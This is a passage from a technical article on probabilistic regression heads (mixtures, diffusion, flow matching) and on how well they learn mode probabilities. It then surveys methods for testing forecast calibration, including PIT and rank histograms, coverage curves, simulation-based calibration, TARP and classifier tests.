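A head can put a peak at every right answer and still give the peaks the wrong probabilities. Each sample looks plausible on its own, so the error shows only in the proportion of samples that land near each answer. In the square example, the two answers at x = 9 are equally likely, but the error is easier to see when they aren't. If positive values of y occur nine times as often as negative ones, both peaks keep their shape, but the one at +3 holds 90% of the probability.

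A mixture density network with one component on each peak learns the mode probabilities almost by counting the training examples in each mode. With 100 examples near x = 9 and mode probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the learned weight has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 0.03, assuming the components have not merged. Diffusion and flow-matching heads learn these probabilities less directly.

### What the score leaves out

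Multiplying a density by a constant does not change its score, the gradient of its logarithm. Making positive values more common multiplies p(y|x) by one constant for y > 0 and by another for y < 0. The score therefore changes only at y = 0, and the density there is so low that no training example will ever have that value.

All the information about proportions sits in that gap. For two peaks of the same shape at +3 and -3, the ratio of their probabilities comes from adding up the score on the way from one to the other:

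$$\log\frac{p(3\mid x)}{p(-3\mid x)}=\int_{-3}^{3}\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\,dy$$

An error of 0.1 in the score all the way across adds 0.6 to the logarithm, which turns 50/50 into 65/35.

*Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching* (Koehler, Heckett and Risteski, 2022) analyses how large these errors can be when a model learns the score of the clean data, with no added noise. Its example resembles two Gaussians of standard deviation 1 centred at +a and -a. If the model has a parameter that moves probability between the peaks, the ratio of the score-matching estimate's variance to that of maximum likelihood is at least a constant times e^(a²/8). Going from a = 4 to a = 8 raises this bound about 400-fold. Without that parameter, score matching did nearly as well as maximum likelihood, so the difficulty was not in fitting the shapes of the peaks.

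They also trained a network with 2,048 hidden units for 300,000 steps on fresh samples from a mixture of two Gaussians. The network learned the whole distribution when the peaks were close together, but when they were far apart it learned the shape of each peak almost perfectly and gave the peaks the wrong weights.

### Learning the proportions from noisy targets

Diffusion training avoids much of this problem because noise spreads the peaks until they overlap. Treat the peaks as points at +a and -a with probabilities w and 1 - w. Bayes' rule adds the prior odds to the formula for equal peaks, and the best denoiser becomes

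$$D(y_t,t)=a\tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha_t a\,y_t}{\sigma_t^2}+\frac12\log\frac{w}{1-w}\right)$$

For w = 0.9 the new term is 1.10. With a = 3, t = 0.5 and a noisy value of 1, the first term is 6, and the output is 3.00 with or without the new term. At t = 1 the first term is 0 and the output is 3(2w - 1), which is 2.4, compared with 0 without the new term. This output is the conditional mean, which determines the proportions of the peaks once their positions are known. Estimating w from the average of 100 targets has a standard error of 0.03, the same as counting the targets at each peak.

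A denoiser that assumes 50/50 when the truth is 90/10 pays for its mistake only at high noise:

| Noise level t | Extra loss when predicting y | Extra loss when predicting the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | about 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

Small errors at these noise levels change how many samples end in each mode. A denoiser that has learned w = 0.85 instead of 0.9 outputs 2.1 at t = 1 instead of 2.4. Its loss there is only 0.09 higher than a perfect denoiser's, an increase of about 3%, but 15% of the samples end at -3 instead of 10%.

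Theory published since 2025 supports the view that training on many noise levels removes the obstacle that Koehler and colleagues found. *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025) proved that fitting a statistical model with the diffusion loss becomes as accurate as maximum likelihood as the amount of data grows. In *Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation*, Lütke Schwienhorst, Klein and Lederer (2026) studied how accurately the mixture weight of two Gaussians with known centres can be estimated from finite data. Their error bound for score matching on clean data gets worse as the centres move apart, but their bound for the diffusion loss does not, provided that training reaches a high enough noise level.

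*Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) defines a sensitivity index that can be computed for a given problem. The index is the smallest possible ratio of the diffusion loss above its minimum to the squared error in the weight w. For two Gaussians of standard deviation 1 that lie 9 apart, in any number of dimensions, the squared error in w is at most about 2.7 times this excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.001 limits the error in w to about 0.05. The guarantee covers Gaussian peaks, and it depends on the noise schedule, because the index averages over noise levels and only some of them carry information about w.

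### The moment of commitment

During sampling, a sample commits to one answer in a short stretch of the path. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, call this speciation and measure it by cloning. They stop the sampler partway, copy the current value, and let the two copies continue with independent noise. The copies end in the same class about half the time if the sample has not yet committed, and always if it has.

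The change happens when the noise becomes about as large as the difference between the classes. The condition is Λα_t² = σ_t², where Λ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. In the two-point example with equal weights, Λ is 9 and the condition gives t = 0.75, the level at which the single noisy peak splits in two. Two copies made at that level end at the same answer 77.5% of the time. Biroli and colleagues found the same figure at the transition in high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, and their formula also predicted the transition well for networks trained on pairs of image classes, such as pandas and seashores.

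In many dimensions, samples commit to a mode very early. Suppose the target is 900 numbers that are either all +1 or all -1. Along the line between the two answers, this is the two-point problem with a = √900 = 30, and the condition gives t = 0.968. A sampler with ten equal steps goes from t = 1.0 to t = 0.9 in its first step and skips the whole transition. With w = 0.9 and a perfect denoiser, it sends 0.14% of its samples to the rarer answer, which should get 10%. With a = 3, the same sampler sends 8.0% there. Every sample still lands on a valid answer, so inspecting samples individually would not reveal the error.

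Aranguri, Biroli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Noise Schedules of Generative Models in High Dimensions*, analysed this trade-off for the two most common types of noise schedule. With equal denoising steps, the schedule that shrinks the data as it adds noise recovers the distribution within each mode but misses the difference in probability between modes. The schedule that adds ever more noise without shrinking the data recovers that difference but misses the distribution within each mode. Either schedule recovers both when the steps are spaced to suit it.

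Dennehy and colleagues saw the same kind of failure on real data. They trained a diffusion model on compressed images of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of which were ones. With a standard schedule and 100 steps, the relative error in the generated share of ones was no more than 1%. With a schedule they designed to cut the sensitivity index tenfold, the relative error was 31%, or about 12 percentage points, although the images looked about as good. Methods that speed up sampling by taking fewer steps could cause the same kind of error.

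An imperfect denoiser can also give modes the wrong probability. Biroli and colleagues point out that regularisation, which smooths the learned score and keeps a model from reproducing its training examples, may also make the model generate realistic samples in the wrong proportions.

Guidance, a common technique in image generation, changes the proportions even when the denoiser and the schedule are both good. The sampler runs the denoiser with the input and without it, and exaggerates the difference by a factor g:

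$$D_{\text{guided}}=D_{\text{without }x}+g\,\bigl(D_{\text{with }x}-D_{\text{without }x}\bigr)$$

Suppose that +3 and -3 are equally likely before x is known, and that x makes +3 70% likely. With perfect denoisers and ten equal steps, 72% of samples end at +3 when the guidance weight g is 1, and 95% do when g = 3. Guidance with g > 1 suits a user who wants one output that clearly fits the input, but a head whose samples must represent probabilities should use g = 1.

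### Mixtures and flow matching on four scientific problems

Guilhoto and colleagues argue that mixtures need far fewer examples than diffusion or flow matching to learn the weights of separate modes. They cite Koehler and colleagues and Biroli and colleagues for the claim that diffusion and flow matching need exponentially many examples to learn them. Neither cited paper proves this for the diffusion loss. Koehler and colleagues' result is for training without added noise, and Biroli and colleagues' exponential requirement is the number of examples needed to keep a perfectly trained model from reproducing its training data.

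Their experiments are separate evidence. For the first two problems, Guilhoto and colleagues trained 12 networks per head at each of eight dataset sizes. One problem is to recover a position z from z/2 + 0.7 sin(5z) plus noise, where several positions can give the same reading. The other is the equation ds/dt = r + s² with r hidden, where the target is 20 successive values of s. On both, the squared-error networks predicted averages of incompatible answers. The other two heads had these average test NLLs (lower is better):

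| Training examples | Wavy curve, mixture | Wavy curve, flow matching | Hidden r, mixture | Hidden r, flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.73 | 16.71 | 87.3 | 665.9 |
| 100 | 2.48 | 5.41 | 77.4 | 146.0 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 50.6 | 16.1 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 3.4 | -9.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.00 | -5.5 | -12.8 |
| 10,000 | -0.04 | -0.05 | -13.9 | -14.0 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and differ slightly from the main-text ones given earlier for the hidden-r problem. The paper presents the gap at 50 examples as a clear advantage for mixtures when data are scarce, but neither head is useful with so few examples. The values of s stay between about -2 and 10, so a forecaster who ignored the starting value and gave each time step a Gaussian with the right overall mean and variance would score 64 or lower. Both heads did worse than that with 50 and 100 examples. They first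 beat it at 200, where flow matching was ahead, and flow matching stayed ahead up to 5,000. This goes against the paper's advice to prefer mixtures for fewer than 10,000 examples.

Much of the gap between the two heads at the smallest training sizes looks like overfitting. On the wavy curve, both heads scored worse with 50 examples than a uniform guess over the possible positions, which scores 1.10. Guilhoto and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller backbone, three layers of 64 units instead of five of 128. At 50 examples, flow matching's score fell from 16.71 to 3.01 and the mixture's from 2.73 to 1.55. At 100 examples, the two were level at about 0.5. At 10,000 examples, the mixture scored better with the smaller backbone, at -0.043 against 0.003 for flow matching.

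The third problem follows a particle that drag and gravity bring to rest at one of three bodies. The network predicts 11 positions along the path from the starting point. Guilhoto and colleagues tested three versions:

| Version | Mixture NLL | Flow-matching NLL |
|---|---|---|
| One body, chosen at random, attracts the particle | -32.6 | -30.6 |
| All three attract it, starting point known with noise | -28.4 | -27.5 |
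| All three attract it, starting point known exactly | -32.8 | -30.7 |

The mixture had the better NLL each time, but probably not because of its weights. In the first version, each body is the destination a third of the time. For wrong weights alone to raise NLL by 2, flow matching would have to give one body about 98% of the probability, but Guilhoto and colleagues report that it predicted the overall distribution of destinations accurately. The difference more likely comes from the width and shape of the predicted paths. NLL is generally not very sensitive to errors in proportions: predicting 50/50 when the truth is 90/10 raises it by only 0.37. None of the four experiments measured the weights directly, which would require counting samples near each answer and comparing the counts with the true frequencies.

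The fourth problem is the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions circle chaotically around two lobes. The networks learned to predict the next small change in position from noisy observations, and then took their own predictions as input. Guilhoto and colleagues compared the predicted and true clouds of positions using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of points.

| Network | Weights | Discrepancy (× 10⁻⁴) |
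|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 66,947 | 225.1 |
| Mixture, 9 components | 74,687 | 8.1 |
| Recurrent mixture, 8 components | 58,040 | 3.8 |

The squared-error network's orbits grew too large, and the plain mixture's became noisy over long runs. Only the recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier positions, reproduced the two lobes with their holes. The test did not include flow matching or a single-Gaussian head. Like the mixture, a single-Gaussian head would add random variation to every step, so the plain mixture's 27-fold improvement over squared error may have little to do with its several peaks.

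The design of the problems also suits a mixture. The hidden r took only five values, so each starting point led to at most five narrow bundles of paths, and the mixture had 15 components to cover them. If r had varied continuously, the possible paths would have formed a curved sheet, which Gaussian components can only cover piece by piece. Flow matching makes no assumption about the number or shape of the branches. It should do better relative to the mixture on problems with many combinations of modes, strongly curved or sharp-edged answers, or targets with hundreds of coordinates, and the table suggests that a few hundred examples can be enough for this even in a simple case. It was also the only implicit head in the comparison, as Guilhoto and colleagues acknowledge. A diffusion head that weights noise levels differently might learn the proportions better or worse.

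The mixture is still faster because it needs only one run of the network per prediction. Guilhoto and colleagues give the example of a control loop that runs 1,500 times a second, where a mixture may be the only head of this kind that is fast enough.

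## Testing calibration when the output is one number

With real data we do not know the true p(y|x), and one outcome cannot show that a predicted probability is wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. We can still check calibration over many held-out cases. Kneissl and colleagues note that people who evaluate diffusion models for regression rarely do this.

### The probability integral transform

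The probability integral transform (PIT) of a held-out case is u = F(y), the predicted cumulative distribution F evaluated at the observed target y. It is the share of the predicted probability that lies below the target, so a target at the predicted median has a PIT of 0.5. If every forecast equals the true conditional distribution, the target falls below the predicted 30% quantile in 30% of cases, and the same holds at every other level. The PIT values are then uniform between 0 and 1, and their histogram should be flat.

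A U-shaped histogram means targets land in the tails of the forecasts too often, usually because the forecasts are too narrow. If the truth is Gaussian and the forecast has half the correct standard deviation, the lowest and highest tenths of the histogram each hold 26% of the cases. With twice the correct standard deviation, they each hold 0.5%, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. A slope indicates bias. If the bars rise to the right, targets land in the upper part of the forecasts too often, so the forecasts are too low.

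Each shape can have other causes. *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance* (2026) calls the two symmetric shapes "side spikes" and "middle bumps", and notes that side spikes also appear when most of the predicted probability is far from the truth. A U also appears when forecasts are too high in some situations and too low in others.

Wrong mode probabilities appear as a step in the PIT histogram. Suppose a head gives +3 and -3 equal probability at x = 9, but the target is near +3 in 90% of cases. Targets near -3 have PIT values below 0.5 and targets near +3 have values above it, so the left half of the histogram holds 10% of the cases and the right half holds 90%.

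### Rank histograms

Many generative heads supply samples instead of a formula for F. For these, we can draw m samples for each input, sort them, and find the target's rank among them, from 1 (below every sample) to m + 1 (above every sample). If the samples come from the true distribution, the target is one more draw from it, so every rank is equally likely. Meteorologists developed this rank histogram to check ensembles of weather forecasts, and its shapes mean the same as those of the PIT histogram.

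The obvious choice is one bar for each rank, but this can produce far too many bars. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, gives a way to use any number. Replace the rank r with

$$\tilde r=\frac{r-1+U}{m+1}$$

where U is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and draw a histogram of these values. They are also the PIT values of the distribution that puts probability 1/m on each sample, with a random number filling in the jumps.

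The number of samples limits which intervals one can test. The range from the smallest to the largest of m samples should contain the target with probability (m - 1)/(m + 1), so testing a 90% interval takes at least 19 samples and a 99% interval at least 199.

### How many cases the histogram needs

A histogram from a perfect forecaster is not exactly flat. If the bars are scaled to an average height of 1, the average squared deviation from that height is about (k - 1)/n for k bars and n cases. With ten bars, this is 0.09 for 100 cases and 0.009 for 1,000 cases.

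Heinrich asked more than 15 statisticians to judge whether histograms looked uniform. A rule that rejected a histogram when its average squared deviation exceeded 0.1 agreed with about four in five of their 432 judgements. With 100 cases, this rule would reject a perfect forecaster's histogram about 5% of the time if it had five bars and about 33% of the time if it had nine. With 50 cases, it would reject even a five-bar histogram about a third of the time.

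Heinrich recommends about ten histogram bars at most and a formal test of uniformity for small samples. Two bars are never enough, because they cannot show whether forecasts are too wide or too narrow. The calculations also assume independent cases, but neighbouring points on one weather map are correlated, so a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand separate days.

### Coverage curves

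A coverage curve plots the share of targets that fall inside their predicted regions against the regions' stated level, from 0 to 100%. Each case has its own region at each level. A calibrated forecaster's curve follows the diagonal, and a curve below it means the regions are too small. At a true coverage of 90%, the observed share has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 cases, 0.9 with 1,000 and 0.3 with 10,000.

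Checking the coverage of prediction intervals at one level is not enough to test calibration. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest, using 5,136 forecasts. A standard time-series model had the 90% intervals with coverage closest to 90%, containing 90.4% of the observations, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%.

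For central intervals, which leave equal probability on each side, the coverage curve adds no information to the PIT histogram. A target with PIT value u lies inside the central interval of level c when |2u - 1| ≤ c. This condition treats PIT values of 0.2 and 0.8 alike, so a deficit at one cancels an equal excess at the other. The head that gives 50% to a mode with a true probability of 90% has a perfect coverage curve because the deficit in the left half of its PIT histogram matches the excess in the right half.

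Central intervals also work badly when the modes are separate. At x = 9, the exact 90% central interval runs from about -3.1 to 3.1 and consists mostly of impossible values. The highest-density region, the smallest region that holds 90% of the probability, consists of two intervals with a total width of 0.55. Such regions can be tested without constructing them, by computing the density of the target and of several hundred samples. The target is inside the 90% region if at most 90% of the samples have a higher density than it does. This test needs a head that can compute densities, and it also fails to detect the wrong mode probabilities, because the head's two peaks are equally high.

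### The Gaussian head in the square example

At x = 9, every target lies about one predicted standard deviation from the mean that the ideal Gaussian head predicts, so the PIT values are all close to 0.16 or 0.84. The same happens at every x with well-separated modes, because the predicted standard deviation grows with the distance between them. Over all inputs, about 42% of the PIT values fall between 0.1 and 0.2 and another 42% between 0.8 and 0.9.

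The coverage of its central intervals is almost a step:

| Stated level | Targets caught at x = 9 | Targets caught over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 8% |
| 60% | 0% | 12% |
| 70% | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 100% | 95% |
| 90% | 100% | 99% |

If a report gave only the 90% row, this head's intervals would look slightly too wide. The few targets that fall inside the 60% interval have small x, where the two modes merge into one.

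### A forecaster that passes without looking at x

A forecaster that ignores x and always predicts the uniform distribution on [-5, 5] has a PIT value of (y + 5)/10, which is exactly uniform because y is. It passes the PIT test, the rank histogram and the coverage curve, but its average CRPS is 1.67, worse than the Gaussian head's 1.51. The Gaussian head fails all the calibration tests but is still the more useful forecast, because it narrows the range of y when x is small.

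Astronomers have seen the same thing on simulated galaxies. A galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light, indicates its distance. Astronomers often have to estimate redshift from the galaxy's brightness through a few colour filters, and the estimates can have several modes because galaxies at different distances can look alike. *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches* (Schmidt, Malz and colleagues, 2020) compared eleven methods with a deliberately uninformative control, trainZ, which gives every galaxy the redshift distribution of the whole training set.

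One of their tests measures the fraction of PIT values below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, which should be 0.0002. trainZ scored exactly 0.0002, while four of the real methods exceeded 0.02. *StratLearn-z* (2024) cites trainZ as evidence that a perfect PIT histogram does not show how much information a forecast contains.

Gneiting and colleagues built a simulation around this problem. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number μ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and then an outcome from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters predicted the outcome:

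| Forecaster | Caught by 90% interval | Average width of interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: knows μ and predicts the true distribution | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Ignores μ and predicts the overall distribution | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Puts half the probability on a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Chooses at random between a shift of +½, a shift of -½ and a variance of 1.69 | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

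The PIT histograms of all four forecasters looked flat, even though every forecast from the last one, which comes from the meteorologist Hamill, is wrong. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* explains more generally that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram.

Results like these are why Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. In practice, this means discarding forecasters that fail the calibration tests, then choosing the one with the narrowest regions from the rest. Both steps are needed because choosing by width alone would reward overconfidence, while calibration tests alone cannot distinguish the ideal forecaster from one that ignores the input. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes such differences in sharpness to the information the forecasts use. In the square example, the uniform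 forecaster is as sharp as a calibrated forecaster can be without using x.

The CRPS rewards both calibration and sharpness, so a poor score could come from bias, excessive width or a missing mode. Separate tests such as the PIT histogram remain useful because they can help tell these causes apart.

### Calibration within subgroups

Errors in different groups of cases can cancel, so a forecaster can appear calibrated even when its forecasts are sharper on average than the true distributions. One construction from Gneiting and colleagues has two equally common kinds of case, whose true distributions are Gaussians around zero with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. For the wide kind, the forecaster predicts an equal mixture of Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. For the narrow kind, it predicts the same shape at half the width. It is overconfident on the wide kind and underconfident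 on the narrow kind, but the PIT histogram over all cases is flat. The forecasts have an average variance of 0.325, compared with 0.505 for the true distributions.

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest forecaster is the ideal one if the calibration requirement is strict enough, for example if it applies to every subsequence of cases. They proved a weak version only for forecasters who always issue the same distribution. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) also proves a weak form. Nobody can test every subsequence, but one can split the held-out cases into groups and repeat the tests in each.

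In the square example, this shows that the uniform forecaster is miscalibrated conditional on x. Its central 90% interval, from -4.5 to 4.5, contains nearly every target when x is below 20 and almost none when x is above 20.

Testing calibration within small groups produces false alarms, because coverage varies by chance even when the forecaster is calibrated. If its cases fall into ten groups of 100, the 90% intervals in the worst group will typically contain only about 85% of outcomes.

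The groups must depend on the input and not on the target. For example, if the target is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input x is the target plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, the exact forecaster's 90% interval is x/2 ± 1.16. Among cases where the target is 3, this interval contains the target only 25% of the time, because the exact forecast accounts for how rare such values are. For targets near zero, it contains the target about 98% of the time. Neither figure is a fault in the forecast, since no forecaster knows the target in advance.

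### The square example with four trained heads

Baattrup and colleagues tested four heads on 10,000 held-out examples of the square problem, with five training runs per head. The generative heads drew 500 samples per example, though the CRPS stabilized by about 100. The histogram mismatch is the chi-squared statistic for the overall histogram of y (ideally near 49). The coverage error is the area between the coverage curve and the diagonal.

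| Head | RMSE | CRPS | Histogram mismatch | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.88 | 2.49 | 434,000 | – |
| Gaussian | 4.05 | 1.51 | 5,400 | 0.0057 |
| Two-component mixture | 4.06 | 1.29 | 61 | 0.0109 |
| Normalizing flow | 4.09 | 1.29 | 53 | 0.0117 |

The ranking by RMSE is almost the reverse of the ranking by CRPS. The generative heads' RMSE is for single samples and agrees with the 4.08 expected from exact draws. When Baattrup and colleagues averaged the flow's 500 samples, its RMSE fell to 2.88 and its CRPS rose to 2.49, the same as the squared-error network's. Training the squared-error network with an added penalty for getting the overall distribution wrong reduced the histogram mismatch to 28,300 but worsened the CRPS slightly, to 2.59.

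The Gaussian head has the smallest coverage error in Baattrup and colleagues' test, even though its own intervals are badly calibrated. The ideal Gaussian head's central intervals have an error of about 0.2 by the same measure. The difference arises because Baattrup and colleagues tested regions built with conformal prediction rather than the heads' own regions. Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to set the size of the regions so that they reach the stated coverage. Araz and Spannowsky (2025) advocate the procedure for particle physics in *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, but note that it does not improve a model's raw performance.

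For each head, 1,000 examples were used to set one threshold on the negative log-likelihood (NLL) per coverage level, and the coverage curve was computed on the other 9,000. Any head, even a poor one, would come close to the diagonal under this procedure. The remaining error depends on which examples were used to set the thresholds, and chance alone would make it about 0.010 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. All three heads fall within that range, so the column can't be used to rank them. The variation between training runs was small (0.0001 for the Gaussian head), probably because all the runs used the same split.

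The size of the regions is more informative. According to the appendix, the Gaussian head's 90% regions cover more than half of [-5, 5] on average, while those of the mixture and the flow are a few times narrower and consist of two separate intervals. This fits the theory, which gives an average width of about 6.6 for an ideal Gaussian head's conformal regions and 0.9 for regions that hold exactly 90% of the true distribution at every x.

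The heads also differ in how their coverage varies with x. Baattrup and colleagues found that the Gaussian head's 90% regions contained too many targets at small x and too few at large x. An ideal Gaussian head's NLL rises with x because its predicted distribution gets wider, so a single threshold accepts nearly every target for x below about 20 and rejects nearly every target above it. Its average coverage is 90%, but it fails in the same way as the uniform forecaster. The mixture and flow heads' regions contained slightly too few targets where the two modes merge and slightly too many where the modes are far apart.

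### Reconstructing top quarks

In the second benchmark, the networks had to predict the momentum and energy of a top quark and its antiquark, using about 950,000 simulated collisions. The detector measures two charged particles, several jets (sprays of particles) and the total sideways momentum that the two neutrinos carried off. That total constrains only two combinations of the six unknown components of the neutrinos' momenta. It is also unclear which jet came from which quark.

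From these predictions, Baattrup and colleagues computed an angle between one of the charged particles and the top antiquark. This angle often has several plausible values. They compared two flows, two networks trained on squared error and an algebraic solver. The solver uses the known particle masses to find up to four solutions and keeps one. It finds none in about 10% of collisions, and they left those collisions out of its scores. The histogram mismatch should be near 99 here.

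| Method | RMSE (radians) | CRPS | Histogram mismatch | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic solver | 1.740 | 1.036 | 462 | – |
| Squared error | 1.506 | 0.943 | 14,901 | – |
| Squared error with penalty | 1.517 | 0.950 | 11,015 | – |
| Normalizing flow | 1.780 | 0.552 | 262 | 0.0238 |
| Continuous flow (flow matching) | 1.816 | 0.566 | 224 | 0.0886 |

Again the squared-error network has the best RMSE and the flows have by far the best CRPS. The penalty acts on the overall distributions of two other quantities, the quark pair's mass and sideways momentum. For the sideways momentum, which mostly has one plausible value per collision, the penalty cut the mismatch from 7,189 to 651, close to the normalizing flow's 489. When Baattrup and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for the angle, that penalty barely fell during training.

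The squared-error network loses its lead in RMSE when the flows report the average of their samples. The average angle over 500 samples had an RMSE of 1.264 for the normalizing flow and 1.277 for the continuous one. The flows do better because they compute an angle for each sample and then average the angles, whereas the squared-error network averages momenta and then computes the angle from that average. The order matters when the computation is nonlinear. In the square example at x = 9, squaring the average of y gives 0, but averaging y² gives 9. For all four quantities in the benchmark, the flows' averages had a lower RMSE than either squared-error network.

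The normalizing flow's regions caught slightly too few targets and the continuous flow's regions caught far too few, although the two had nearly the same CRPS. Baattrup and colleagues suggest that numerical integration makes the continuous flow's densities inaccurate, and that flow matching does not train the likelihood that the regions use. But conformal regions should reach the stated coverage even when the densities are wrong, as long as the calibration and test events are alike and the same calculation is used for both. With 1,000 calibration events, chance would produce an error of about 0.01, far less than the continuous flow's 0.0886. Something else must have contributed, such as a difference between the two sets of events or a coverage calculation other than the one described. The result is therefore weak evidence that continuous flows are less trustworthy in general, especially since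 each flow was trained only once.

Baattrup and colleagues also plotted the coverage of the 90% regions against the true value of each quantity. Coverage was below 90% throughout for both flows, and it was lowest when the quark pair's sideways momentum exceeded about 450 GeV, where training examples are scarce. The researchers attribute this to extrapolation. But they grouped the events by true value, so even regions from the exact conditional distribution would probably have covered too few of these rare events.

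## Testing and correcting calibration in many dimensions

The PIT and rank histograms both rely on sorting numbers, but vectors such as (1, 4) and (2, 3) have no natural order. One can test each coordinate separately, but a head can pass all of these tests and still combine the coordinates wrongly. The earlier head does this when it draws two signs independently although the target is always (+1, +1) or (-1, -1).

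Tests for vectors therefore turn each held-out case into one number that can depend on all the coordinates, then check whether these numbers follow the distribution that an exact head would give. The choice of number determines which errors a test can detect.

### Simulation-based calibration

Many of these tests come from simulation-based inference, in which scientists infer the unknown quantities behind an observation. They draw the unknowns y, such as the masses of two colliding black holes, from an assumed prior distribution. A simulator turns y into an observation x, and a network learns p(y|x) from many such pairs. The simulator can also generate new pairs for testing.

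Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out a test that needs only samples from the head:

1. Draw y from the prior and simulate x.
2. Draw L samples from the head at x.
3. Choose a function f that turns a vector into one number, such as its first coordinate. Count the samples whose f is smaller than that of the true y.
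4. Repeat for many pairs and draw a histogram of the counts.

If the head is exact, every count from 0 to L is equally likely, as in a rank histogram, and this holds for any f. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 cases per bar. They also suggest using 1,023 samples instead of 1,000, because the 1,024 possible counts then divide evenly into bars.

The error in the head with independent signs shows up in the product of the two coordinates. The true product is always +1, but about half of the head's samples give -1. If tied values get random ranks, the true product always lands in the upper half of the rank histogram.

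As with the tests for single numbers, a forecaster that ignores x and always predicts the overall distribution of y passes, because its ranks are uniform for any f that depends on y alone. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed that rank tests can catch such a forecaster if f also depends on x, which many researchers had thought impossible. The paper recommends using the likelihood p(x|y), the probability density of the observation given the unknowns, as f. In the square example, the likelihood is highest when y² is close to x. At x = 9, the true y has a higher likelihood than about 97% of the uniform forecaster's samples on average, so the ranks cluster near the top.

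*Posterior SBC* (2025) notes that using the likelihood as the test quantity also replaces many separate histograms with one. If 100 coordinates were tested separately at the 5% level, about five would fail by chance. However, computing the likelihood requires a formula for p(x|y), which many simulators and nearly all real datasets lack.

### Highest-density coverage

The highest-density region test works in any number of dimensions. It computes the share of samples with a higher predicted density than the true y, so it is in effect a rank test in which f is the head's own density. Mixtures, normalizing flows and autoregressive heads can compute that density quickly, but a diffusion head has to integrate along a path for every sample.

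A forecaster that ignores x also passes this test, because its density depends only on y. The head with independent signs passes too. Its density has four equally high peaks, and the true values fall on only two of them, but within those two they are spread over the density levels just as the samples are.

### Random reference points

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), which needs only samples and a measure of distance. For each held-out case, one picks a reference point r, draws samples from the head, and computes the share that lie closer to r than the true y does. If the head is exact, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

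Lemos and colleagues constructed Gaussian forecasts whose errors depended on where the true value lay but had exactly the right distribution over all cases. The TARP curve departed from the diagonal, while the highest-density curve followed it and missed the error. They also reconstructed 256-pixel images of distant galaxies from views distorted by another galaxy's gravity. With 500 simulated cases and 1,000 samples per case, an exact sampler passed the TARP test, while a slightly biased diffusion sampler failed.

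A head is provably exact if its coverage is right for every way of placing the reference points, including ways that depend on x. A practical test pools a limited set of placements, so errors can cancel. For the head with independent signs, a reference point near (+1, +1) puts half of the shares below ¼ and the other half above ¾. A point near (+1, -1) puts all of them between ¼ and ¾. If the points fall evenly over the four quadrants, the pooled shares are uniform and the head passes despite the error. A single fixed reference point, or a separate histogram for each quadrant, reveals it.

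The forecaster that ignores x also passes unless the reference points depend on x. Lemos and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that estimated a number from 50 noisy readings. A forecaster that always returned the prior passed when the reference points were random, but failed when each point was the first reading plus a random shift. If the reference point in the square example is √x, then at x = 9 about half of the uniform forecaster's shares are near 0.01 and the other half near 0.8.

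### Training a classifier to find the difference

Testing with a classifier does not require choosing f in advance. One labels the held-out pairs (x, y) as real, then replaces each y with a sample from the head and labels the new pairs as generated. The classifier, a second network, trains on some of these pairs to tell the two kinds apart, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs is the test result. If the head is exact, the real and generated pairs have the same distribution and the expected accuracy is 50%.

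Because the classifier receives x and all coordinates of y together, it can detect both errors that the other tests tend to miss. For the head with independent signs, the best classifier labels every mixed-sign pair as generated and every other pair as real, and it is correct 75% of the time. For the uniform forecaster at x = 9, the best possible accuracy is about 95%.

An accuracy of 50% can also mean that the classifier is too weak or has too little data, so passing the test is only as convincing as the classifier is good. Another problem is that a classifier comparing a predicted distribution with the true one can miss the direction of the error. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) give an example in which the classifier separates a forecast that is too narrow from the truth exactly as well as one that is too wide. The difference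 matters to scientists who want to rule out values of a physical constant, because a forecast that is too narrow can exclude the correct value.

### The trust crisis and later evidence

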